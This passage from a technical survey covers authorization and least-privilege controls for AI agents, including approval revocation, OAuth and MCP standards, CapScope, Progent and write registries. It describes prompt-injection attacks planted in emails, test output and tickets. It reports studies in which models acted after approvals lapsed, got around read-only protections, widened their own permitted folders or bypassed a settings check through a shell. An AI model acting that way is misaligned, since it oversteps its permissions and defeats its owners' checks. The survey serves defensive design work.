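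A single justification *J* must satisfy every condition (∃*J* ∀ conditions); it isn't enough for different justifications to satisfy different conditions. Suppose approval 3 is still live but covers version 7 of a support ticket, which is now at version 8. Approval 4 covers version 8, but somebody has revoked it. A careless check could combine approval 3's live status with approval 4's version number and allow a change that no valid approval covers.

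The service must also perform the check and the change as one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse in between. This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation for the exact change that expires quickly. The reservation can remain valid after the approval lapses. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change may happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a 5-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds.

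Santos-Grueiro tested whether models could check for themselves that a change was still authorized. Five models were given 18 tasks and told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change, out of 36 unless stated.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
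|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some runs. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since in some runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. But in the runs where rereading would have revealed it, GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of 14 and Sonnet in 9. The strongest models almost always stopped when someone told them about the change, but an unattended agent can't count on being told, and only GPT regularly checked the status tool.

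When the service enforced the rule, no unauthorized changes got through. This follows from the design, because the test judged changes by the same rule. The more informative result is that the check refused no legitimate changes in these tasks and added less than a millisecond of delay. In a separate coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs where the approval had lapsed and the service did not check it. When the service did check, they never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

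However, a re-check can be too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three rules on a PostgreSQL database while another program altered its contents. A rule that refused to proceed after any change blocked 100% of the actions that were still safe, one that looked for a new version of the relevant record blocked 80%, and one that tested the specific facts making the action safe blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write that the researchers had defined in advance, but the third failed to stop five other hazards that it didn't cover, so its precision depends on someone listing the right facts.

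Zheng and colleagues also found that the version number should come from the harness's record of what the agent read. When they used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

An agent's authority can also shrink without anyone withdrawing an approval. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) numbers each state of an agent's authority. For example, a trading agent might queue an order under state 41. If its trading limit then falls because markets are turbulent, state 42 begins. The gateway rejects the old order, and the agent must seek authorization again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

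### The state of the standards

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current MCP rules, dated 28 July. Authorization remains optional, but servers reached over the web that support it must verify that each token was issued for them and must not pass a client's token to another service. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, so the new rules leave in place the practice that Astrix found to be widespread.

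When an agent using MCP needs more permission, the server refuses its request and lists the scopes required. The client should then ask for those scopes along with the ones it requested before, though an unattended client may give up instead. Asking for both together avoids repeated requests, but a client's permissions tend to grow as it works. Silverlock would allow requests for more permission only within the task's original permission limit, and notes that MCP has no rules of its own for individual tools or their arguments.

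The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has approved OAuth token exchange and structured permissions as proposed standards. Proposals aimed at agents are at an earlier stage. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would add the agent's task, its purpose and detailed limits to a token, such as permission to draft an article but not publish it. It would also require every delegated token to be narrower than its parent, which token exchange does not require. A service can easily enforce the limit on publishing, but it would have more trouble checking each operation against the declared purpose, as Cruz also requires, because a database row added for that purpose looks the same as one added for another.

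Two other drafts deal with the record of who acted for whom. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent it across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, want services to be able to verify the whole chain of actors. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and each version lapses after six months. Cruz's was due to lapse in August 2026 and McGuinness's in November, so companies should not yet treat either as settled.

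The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for agent identity and authorization through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In *Back to the Future*, NIST argues that companies can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens with existing standards, but that many still give agents their employees' passwords because it is quicker. The NCCoE project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents inside companies but not those from untrusted outsiders. Among other questions, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards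 for Agent Identity*. NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and plans a practical guide with working examples. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") lists the project as still soliciting comments.

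## How is the smallest workable set of permissions found?

NIST's question about least privilege is hard to answer because an agent chooses its steps while it runs, and many companies avoid the question. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* says that a company typically gives an agent every tool its role might need, and that the agent keeps them all for every task.

Sometimes the information needed to set an agent's permissions is in material the agent has yet to read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs to read the inbox and send messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward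 the inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate reason to expand the agent's permissions and the malicious instruction are therefore in text the agent has fetched.

"Smallest" also needs a definition. Permission to read one calendar is clearly smaller than permission to read them all, but reading every calendar and editing one are hard to rank because neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that one benchmark for over-privileged tool choices leaves out test cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Real permission lists contain such cases, so someone has to decide which option is worse.

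### Rules written in advance

A hand-written policy is easy to check, and nothing the agent reads can change it. But one set of rules has to suit every task, and *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) points out that the same function may need different rules depending on what the user wants. For example, an agent should be allowed to delete emails when the user asks for a clean-up, but not when the user asks for a summary.

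Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two fixed policies with a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent on 20 file and email tasks. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With a policy that forbade every change, it completed none, because every task required writing something. With a policy that forbade only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2. However, this policy also let the agent obey an email asking it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox.

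Fixed rules work better for the nightly documentation agent than for a general assistant, because the agent does the same job every night and a developer can list its permissions once. For assistants with varied work, researchers have tried to derive the permissions from each task.

### Permissions derived from the task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of emails. If the user asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy might forbid deleting emails and allow sending them only to colleagues and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy.

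With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the permissive policy. Conseca also blocked the planted forwarding request in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, and the policy writer could not know in advance what those tasks would be. The test used only one planted email, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google now uses the design in a commercial agent platform. Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview* describes how proposed tool calls are checked against the user's intent and against rules written in plain English. It also mentions a log of the tokens a language model uses at each turn, which suggests that a model takes part in the checks and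 that they are therefore less predictable than Conseca's.

MiniScope replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. As Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, explain, the agent first submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call and then solves

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan.

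Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and cost(*v*) is the number of different calls that scope *v* permits. Scopes overlap, so the choice isn't obvious. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls can be authorized in more than one way.

This method counts calls shared by two scopes twice, so the solver can choose a broader scope than necessary. Suppose scope A permits 3 calls and scope B permits 4, with 2 in common. Together they permit 5 calls, but their counts add up to 7. The solver would instead choose a single scope that permits 6 calls, even though A and B together permit fewer. Like the sum of resource-action-hours, this method also gives deletion the same weight as reading. Developers can substitute their own weights, but that again requires deciding what "smallest" means.

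Zhu and colleagues tested the solver in December 2025 on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it 20–34% of the time. Because the solver's answers were the standard, this comparison could not show a model doing better than the solver. A more informative check covered nine real ChatGPT and Claude connectors, six of which requested more access than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but its scopes allowed 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough. The extra calls included changing and deleting emails.

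MiniScope treats the agent's plan as untrusted. If planted text adds a deletion to the plan, the solver determines that the plan now needs wider access, and MiniScope prompts the user for permission. The protection depends on the user noticing that the request is odd.

Progent, which first appeared in April 2025, can also limit a call's arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to the user. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver that checks logical formulas then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect immediately when

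*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

because it adds nothing. Any other change needs approval. In the example of Alice's email, adding Slack needs approval, restricting Slack to one recipient does not, and adding the forwarding of emails does. Between approvals, the agent's authority can only shrink. But the solver can't tell a useful expansion from a malicious one.

In their main evaluation, Shi and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. They approved every expansion of permissions automatically to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval switches off the solver's guarantee, so the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When the first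 policy was kept fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With human review, none did, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious recipient.

The gain is smaller in absolute terms for models that resist injection better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text might cause the model that updates the policy to relax it. Shi and colleagues tried attacks aimed at that step, which raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

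### CapScope: different permissions for each agent

Progent can give each agent its own policy, but its multi-agent test used one policy for the whole group. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, argue that a shared policy must include everything the task needs, so every agent in the group can do everything. Their system, CapScope, divides the authority as follows:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a language model receives the developer's request and a list of the project's file names. It predicts what the whole task will need to read, write and run.
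2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as the ceiling for the task.
3. The harness keeps a separate set of capabilities for each agent, where the model cannot edit them. Each capability has a type (read, write or execute) and a scope, such as one folder or one command.
4. When an agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The harness discards any that exceed the ceiling.
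5. Before every tool call, the harness checks the capabilities of the agent that made it.

Formally, a capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is the type and φ is a test that a call's arguments must pass. The harness can derive (*e*, φ′) from it only if every argument that passes φ′ also passes φ.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who wants failing login tests fixed. The ceiling allows reading the project, writing source files and running two commands, one of which runs the tests. The main agent hands the testing to a runner and the fix to a patcher. The runner receives a strict subset of the ceiling that lets it read and run the tests but not write anything. The patcher may write source files.

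An attacker could alter a test file so that the test output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a request to put the new key in the source code. That key would let the attacker forge login tokens. A list of forbidden files would not block the change, because the target is an ordinary source file. A policy for the whole task would also allow it, because the repair requires writing source files. Under CapScope, the runner can read the notice but cannot act on it.

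In May 2026, Bouras and colleagues tested this arrangement with Qwen3.5-Flash on five small Python bugs. They planted instructions in five kinds of text and ran each combination of bug and text three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs in total.

| Rules | Bugs repaired | Attacks carried out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of prohibitions | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 s |
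| One policy per task | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed prohibitions barely helped, because the planted actions looked like normal project work. CapScope repaired as many bugs as the single policy and allowed far fewer attacks. The model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the harness prevented most of the damage. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to permissions wider than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced how the main agent delegated. CapScope ensures only that a sub-agent's authority stays within the ceiling, so a careless delegation can still grant more than the subtask needs.

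Two of CapScope's seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out permission to write the source file. In two others, the runner worked out the correct repair but the main agent never passed it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the repair passed the tests but the run hit the time limit. Runs took longer partly because the model repeated refused calls. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because running the tests executes whatever code the project contains.

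The nightly agent's work could be divided the same way. One agent would read customer tickets but have no write access, and another would update the documentation without seeing the tickets. The summary passed from the first to the second could still carry an instruction planted in a ticket.

### What restrictions cost in finished work

CapScope's permissions were made for each task. Company-wide restrictions usually aren't, and Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what these cost. In a study published in August, they ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each at three levels of restriction:

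- The control level gave the agent administrator rights, an open network and writable files.
- The non-root level removed the administrator rights.
- The strictest level also made system folders read-only, blocked ways of regaining privileges and limited the network to a list of about 205 domains.

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. Before each run, a set of probes confirmed that forbidden operations and common workarounds failed, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the environment and started over in a new one, so a broken restriction never counted as an agent's failure.

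All 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy forbade. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome on the other 82 tasks.

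| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The agents rarely gave up, and on two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code. The owner of an unattended agent may therefore first learn of a missing permission from a large bill.

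The losses depended heavily on how well the restrictions fitted the task. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked at the strictest level, and success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, that solution failed but a different one was possible, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. For a repeated job, this suggests replaying a successful run under the proposed permissions and adding only the permissions it lacks. Some of the measured loss also came from strict grading. On one task, success rose from 0% to 80.6% once the grader accepted a tool installed in a different folder. The study did not test whether the restrictions stop attacks.

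### Requests for more authority during a task

Any limit set in advance will sometimes be too tight. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that an agent pause and request approval when a legitimate task exceeds its scope. CapScope can do the same, with the user approving a single extra capability, but this option was off during its evaluation.

Products differ in how often they require the user's approval. By default, Claude requires it before every tool call, as in the GitHub demonstration. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex requires it only before riskier operations such as network access, and that ChatGPT's connectors require it once, when the user connects a service. Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Requiring approval only once avoids this but leaves broad authority in place.

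Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden on users by simulating three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. A user played by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as with separate approval for each kind of call. Progent required approval less often by another measure, for only 6% of its policy changes. The MiniScope simulation involved no real people, so it can't show whether users would keep reading the prompts after seeing dozens of them. MiniScope needs fewer confirmations because each one covers a group of calls, so a careless approval also grants more access.

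The owner of an unattended agent can have it skip the refused step, stop until morning, or use extra permissions from a short list approved in advance. Automatically approving every request has the same effect as granting the wider permissions from the start, except that it leaves a better record of when the agent used them. For the documentation agent, waiting delays the work by only a day, so refusal is the sensible default. An agent that repairs failing servers may need some extra permissions approved in advance.

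Agents also tend to keep the permissions they gain during a task. When a plan changes, MiniScope keeps all earlier grants and looks for the smallest addition, so permissions can build up over a session. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping authority minimal over a grant's lifetime. An agent can pass every check while holding permissions it no longer needs.

Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to count false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than most, reporting that its system intervened in 94.8% of policy-violating events while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. Both figures are necessary because a system that refused everything would score 100% on the first. Too many refusals can also weaken security.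 OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools.

### A permitted action that nobody authorized

Even the smallest set of permissions that lets an agent do its job may allow something its owner never agreed to. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. An employee would probably recognize the new commitment and ask a manager, while a conventional program would stop because no rule covered the case.

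A tighter spending limit would not help, because a legitimate invoice could come from the same vendor for the same amount. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments. For instance, the payment service could require an approved invoice number with every payment, and a renewal would not have one. That rule would work whatever the agent's reasons, but someone would first have to realise that the same payment call can pay a bill or enter a contract.

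## How does a registry of permitted write targets work?

The rule about invoice numbers works because someone has written down, outside the agent, what an acceptable payment looks like. A write registry does the same for every change an agent makes. It can set narrower limits than a GitHub token, because an entry can name one folder instead of a whole repository. These limits only hold if a program checks each change against the registry.

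Each entry has a target, a permitted operation, limits on number and size, and an owner. The nightly documentation agent needs two entries:

| Part | Documentation | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The `docs/` folder of one repository | The `nightly_report` table |
| Operation | Create and edit files | Add rows |
| Limit on number | 20 files a night | 500 rows a night |
| Limit on size | 200 KB in total | 2 KB per row |
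| Owner | Head of documentation | Head of the data team |

The checking program refuses any write that no registry entry covers. Each entry names an owner, the person who may change the entry and who is notified of refused writes. The entry also sets limits, because an agent can do damage by repeating a permitted operation, such as adding millions of rows to a table.

Suppose a developer renames a setting, and the agent corrects three documentation pages that mention it, changing 14 KB. The checker finds that the entry for `docs/` permits edits and that the change is within the limits of 20 files and 200 KB, so it allows the change. The agent also tries to edit `src/config.py`, a production file where a comment still uses the old name. The checker refuses because no entry covers `src/`, even though nobody listed that folder as forbidden. It would also refuse to delete last month's rows from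 the reporting table, because the entry for that table permits only additions.

An unattended agent can't ask anyone about a refusal, so its wording matters. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions, recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not happen. A bare "denied" may prompt the model to try again or look for a workaround. Joshi leaves open whether better wording stops models from retrying.

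### A list of permitted folders

The simplest registry is a list of folders. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes one in Rel(AI)Build, a program that manages the settings of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. It sorts agents into five tiers. Agents in the "scribe" tier, which is meant for jobs such as writing documentation, may write only in the folders listed for them. When a scribe asks to write a file, the check has four steps:

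1. It removes the project's own folder from the front of the path.
2. It normalizes the rest, which means reducing it to the simplest equivalent path. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder".
3. It refuses the path if any two-dot step remains, because that step would lead out of the project.
4. It refuses the path unless it begins with one of the permitted folders.

For the nightly agent, this would give the following results.

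| Requested path | After normalizing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `docs/setup/install.md` | `docs/setup/install.md` | Accepted |
| `docs/../src/config.py` | `src/config.py` | Refused, outside the permitted folder |
| `../website/index.html` | `../website/index.html` | Refused, outside the project |
| `docs-internal/prices.md` | `docs-internal/prices.md` | Depends on how the list spells the folder |

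The second path shows why normalizing has to come first, since its original text begins with `docs/`. The fourth shows a common mistake, which is to list `docs` without a slash. `docs-internal` then passes because it begins with the same four letters. Joshi includes look-alike folder names among the cases that every harness should test. The safer rule accepts a path only if it begins with a permitted folder's path followed by a slash. Even this rule compares only names, so a link inside `docs/` could still lead a write somewhere else.

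Rel(AI)Build applies the path check only to scribes. Agents in the tier for ordinary coding can write anywhere except a list of prohibited locations. Scribes also have no shell, so they can't bypass the check with a script.

Madatha's tests confirmed that the check rejects disguised paths. Madatha stresses that the tests used only inputs written for the code to catch, so they don't measure how it performs in use. A bigger uncertainty is whether anything enforces the permissions once Rel(AI)Build has written them into an agent's settings. As of June 2026, Claude Code rejected tools outside an agent's declared list, while Codex, Windsurf and others did little or nothing to enforce permissions declared there. Few developers declare any permissions. Madatha found them in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories (0.5%), compared with 33% of the files that define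 ordinary automated jobs on GitHub. The program that searched for permissions was unreliable on agent files, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the gap is very wide.

Marking every file outside `docs/` as read-only is a poor substitute for a registry if the agent runs under an account that can remove the mark. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a language model simulating both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file but got an error because the file was read-only. All three models they tested sometimes removed the protection or got around it, GPT-5.6 Terra most often. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions. These results are a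 good reason to keep the registry and its checker where the agent can't change them.

### Requests that a second job carries out

A stronger design gives the agent no write access. The agent files requests, and a separate program with narrow permissions checks them and makes the changes. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, uses this design. Its agents have read-only permissions by default, and a feature named "safe outputs" handles their writes.

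The documentation half of the nightly agent's registry could look like this, using settings from GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files: ["docs/**"]
    max: 1
    max-patch-files: 20
    max-patch-size: 200
```

The agent may read the repository and request one pull request per run, with changes to at most 20 files and 200 KB, all inside `docs/`. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out what happens next:

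1. Before the first run, a compiler turns these settings into a fixed workflow with separate jobs for the agent and for its writes. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the settings, so that a later check can detect changes to them.
2. The agent starts in an isolated container with a read-only token. It can edit its own copy of the files, but not the repository on GitHub.
3. When the pages are ready, the agent calls a tool that requests a pull request. The server behind the tool checks that the request has the right form and appends it to a file. Nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
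4. The agent finishes. GitHub's storage for job results passes the file of requests to the second job, so the two jobs share no credentials or memory.
5. The second job, which does have write permission, checks the number of requests, cleans the text, filters links, confirms that the target repository is permitted, and resolves references to items that don't exist yet. If a request fails any of these checks, the job never sends it to GitHub.
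6. The job applies the changes to a new branch, a separate line of versions, and opens the pull request.

If the agent had also changed `src/config.py`, the second job would reject the whole set of changes, including the three permitted documentation pages, because every file has to match the list. A developer can instead configure the system to drop certain files and keep the rest. But the agent might then publish a page describing a code change that never reached the repository, so rejecting everything seems safer here.

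This design solves a problem that scoped credentials left open. Opening the pull request still takes a token that can write to the whole repository, but a short, fixed program now holds that token instead of a language model. Hostile code in the agent's container could file any request, but the second job would still apply the limits. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company assumes that an agent will try to write where it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has.

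The numerical limits apply to each run, so the total also depends on how often the agent runs. With a limit of one pull request per run, an agent scheduled nightly can open at most one per night. If the same agent ran whenever a customer filed a ticket, anyone could raise the total by filing more tickets.

Staging also has drawbacks. The agent's tool call returns a success message as soon as the server records the request, so an agent can finish its run and report that it published a page, even though the second job later refuses the request. The agent can't inspect the result of a change and correct it in the same run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes partial remedies. A request can refer to an item that an earlier request will create, and it can wait for an earlier request to succeed. But if a later request fails, the system doesn't undo the earlier ones that succeeded.

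The reporting table needs more work because GitHub's ready-made operations cover its own service and a few others, such as the issue trackers Jira and Linear, but not a company's database. The company could write its own second job to add the rows, but it would also have to write the checks on the number and size of those rows. A database credential that permits only adding rows to one table would be simpler, but it wouldn't stop the agent from adding too many.

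### Who may edit the registry?

A registry offers little protection if the agent can add entries to it. *What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted a new file in a home folder that was off limits to the agent. The agent added the home folder to its list of permitted locations and then created the file. It could do this because the software running it provided a tool for changing its settings, and the tool accepted changes to any of them.

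Hossain and Mahmud propose to divide an agent's settings by what they control. The agent may change capability settings, such as which tools are on, when someone asks. It may not change scope settings, which determine where it can act and who can reach it, or gate settings, which control the checks themselves. In the software they studied, six settings needed protection:

- the folders the agent may write to
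- the people who may send it messages
- the network address where it accepts requests
- the setting that identifies the token callers must present
- the list of forbidden commands
- the check on writes after the agent has read untrusted text

They then tested how often models would change these settings in response to ordinary requests. Six requests named the change directly, and six described only a goal that a protected setting could achieve, such as using the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. Under most conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna received each request six times, for a total of 72 cases per condition. The table shows how many cases ended with a protected value saved.

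| Protection | Change named | Only goal described | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 25 of 72 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 10 of 72 |
| Prompt naming the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 72 |
| Both prompts | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 4 of 36 |
| Check when saving | 0 of 72 | 0 of 71 | 0 of 143 |

Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 35% of cases. On the wifi request, it opened the agent to the local network in 5 of 6 attempts, though the user never mentioned that setting.

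Each written prohibition worked only on requests phrased in similar terms. A prompt that listed the settings by name stopped every request that used those names but had no clear effect on requests that described a goal. A prompt that described the forbidden effects, such as a wider network reach, did the reverse. With the two combined, the model still saved a protected value in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 without a prompt in the same round of testing. Whoever writes such a prompt would have to anticipate every phrasing of a request, because the people who write tickets choose their own words.

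Checking changes when they are saved avoids this problem because the check ignores how the request was phrased. It runs inside the settings tool and compares each change with the six protected settings. It also searches inside larger values, since a change to a whole block of settings could contain a protected one. In 167 cases involving a protected change, GPT-5.6 Luna and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, attempted the change in 65, and the check let none through. For GPT-5.6 Luna, legitimate changes succeeded about as often with the check (22 of 35 cases) as without protection (21 of 36).

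The 65 attempts to change a protected setting are more informative than the fact that none succeeded. That result follows from the code, because a change that the tool refuses never reaches the file. But even with a broken check, no protected setting would have changed if the model had never tried to change one. In an earlier test by Hossain and Mahmud with hostile web pages, no harmful write occurred, but the models never attempted one, so the test gave no evidence that the protection worked. Attempts also indicate what the same model might do in software that lacks the check.

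The 35% is not a general rate. When the pilot requests didn't give permission to change settings, the model changed nothing. The study also didn't reproduce the incident that prompted it, as the request to create a file led to no saved change in 24 attempts. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the models were complying with requests and not acting on their own initiative. The study used only 12 wordings for protected changes, and repeated runs of one wording are not independent. In a small pilot, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved a protected value in 8 of 11 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5 of 11, which suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models. Neither saved a protected value with the check in place.

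The check refuses changes to a protected setting even when the request legitimately comes from the owner, because the tool receives only text and can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message has reached the agent. An owner who wants a change has to edit the file directly. The check also refuses most changes that would narrow a protected setting, because the tool can't always tell narrower from wider. These refusals matter little for the nightly agent's owner, who isn't there to ask for anything, but they protect against requests in the customers' tickets that arrive every day.

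Hossain and Mahmud warn that the check covers only the settings tool, so an agent with a shell can bypass it by rewriting the settings file directly. Their software treats turning on the shell as a capability change, so the agent may do it, and the shell is available from the next start. When they looked for ways around the check, GPT-5.6 Luna used this route in all five valid runs of a request to stop refusing commands. Under their own principle, the shell would count as a scope setting because it gives access to all the others, but the software doesn't yet apply that principle. They advise either withholding the shell or repeating the check when the program loads its settings, though they have not built the repeated check.

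The more general solution is to store the registry where nothing the agent runs can change it. Joshi recommends this for all saved permissions and suggests testing it by trying to change the file with every file tool and from a shell inside the sandbox. Joshi's own harness passed that test, though it fully met only 11 of the catalogue's 30 requirements. The catalogue also describes how a scheduled prompt could expand an unattended agent's permissions by including a command that adds one. A harness should refuse such commands whenever a run starts without a person.

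GitHub keeps the compiled workflow in a folder that safe outputs protects by default, so an agent's pull request can't normally widen the agent's own limits. Someone who takes over the repository can still change the workflow, so GitHub recommends required code review and protected branches. The company in the running example would have to move the registry out of the developer's account before relying on it.

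### What a registry cannot judge

A registry checks where a change goes, what kind of change it is and how large it is, but not whether its content is true. If a planted ticket causes the nightly agent to tell customers to switch off a security feature, the registry would allow the change because it is a small edit in a permitted folder. GitHub's filters can remove links and text that looks like a secret, but a harmful instruction in plain English contains neither. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. Because the agent only opens a pull request, the head of documentation can read the page in the morning before it is published. But safe outputs can also be set to merge pull requests automatically once they pass the company's checks, which may remove the only step at which a person reads the text.

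Other programs may also act on a permitted file later. A file named `CODEOWNERS` sets who must review changes to each part of a repository, and GitHub accepts it inside the `docs/` folder. An agent that can write only documentation could therefore change who reviews the production code. Safe outputs prevents this with a separate list of protected files, which applies even inside permitted folders. The list includes `CODEOWNERS`, lists of outside software to install, instruction files for agents, and every top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, where many tools keep their settings. By default, the second job refuses changes to these files. A developer can have it open an issue instead, so that a person decides.

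The second list prohibits only the cases someone thought to include. Sphinx, a popular documentation tool, runs `conf.py` as code each time it builds a site. That file is often in the documentation folder, but GitHub's list doesn't include it. Limiting the nightly agent's entry to text pages would exclude `conf.py`, `CODEOWNERS`, and similar files that nobody has thought of.

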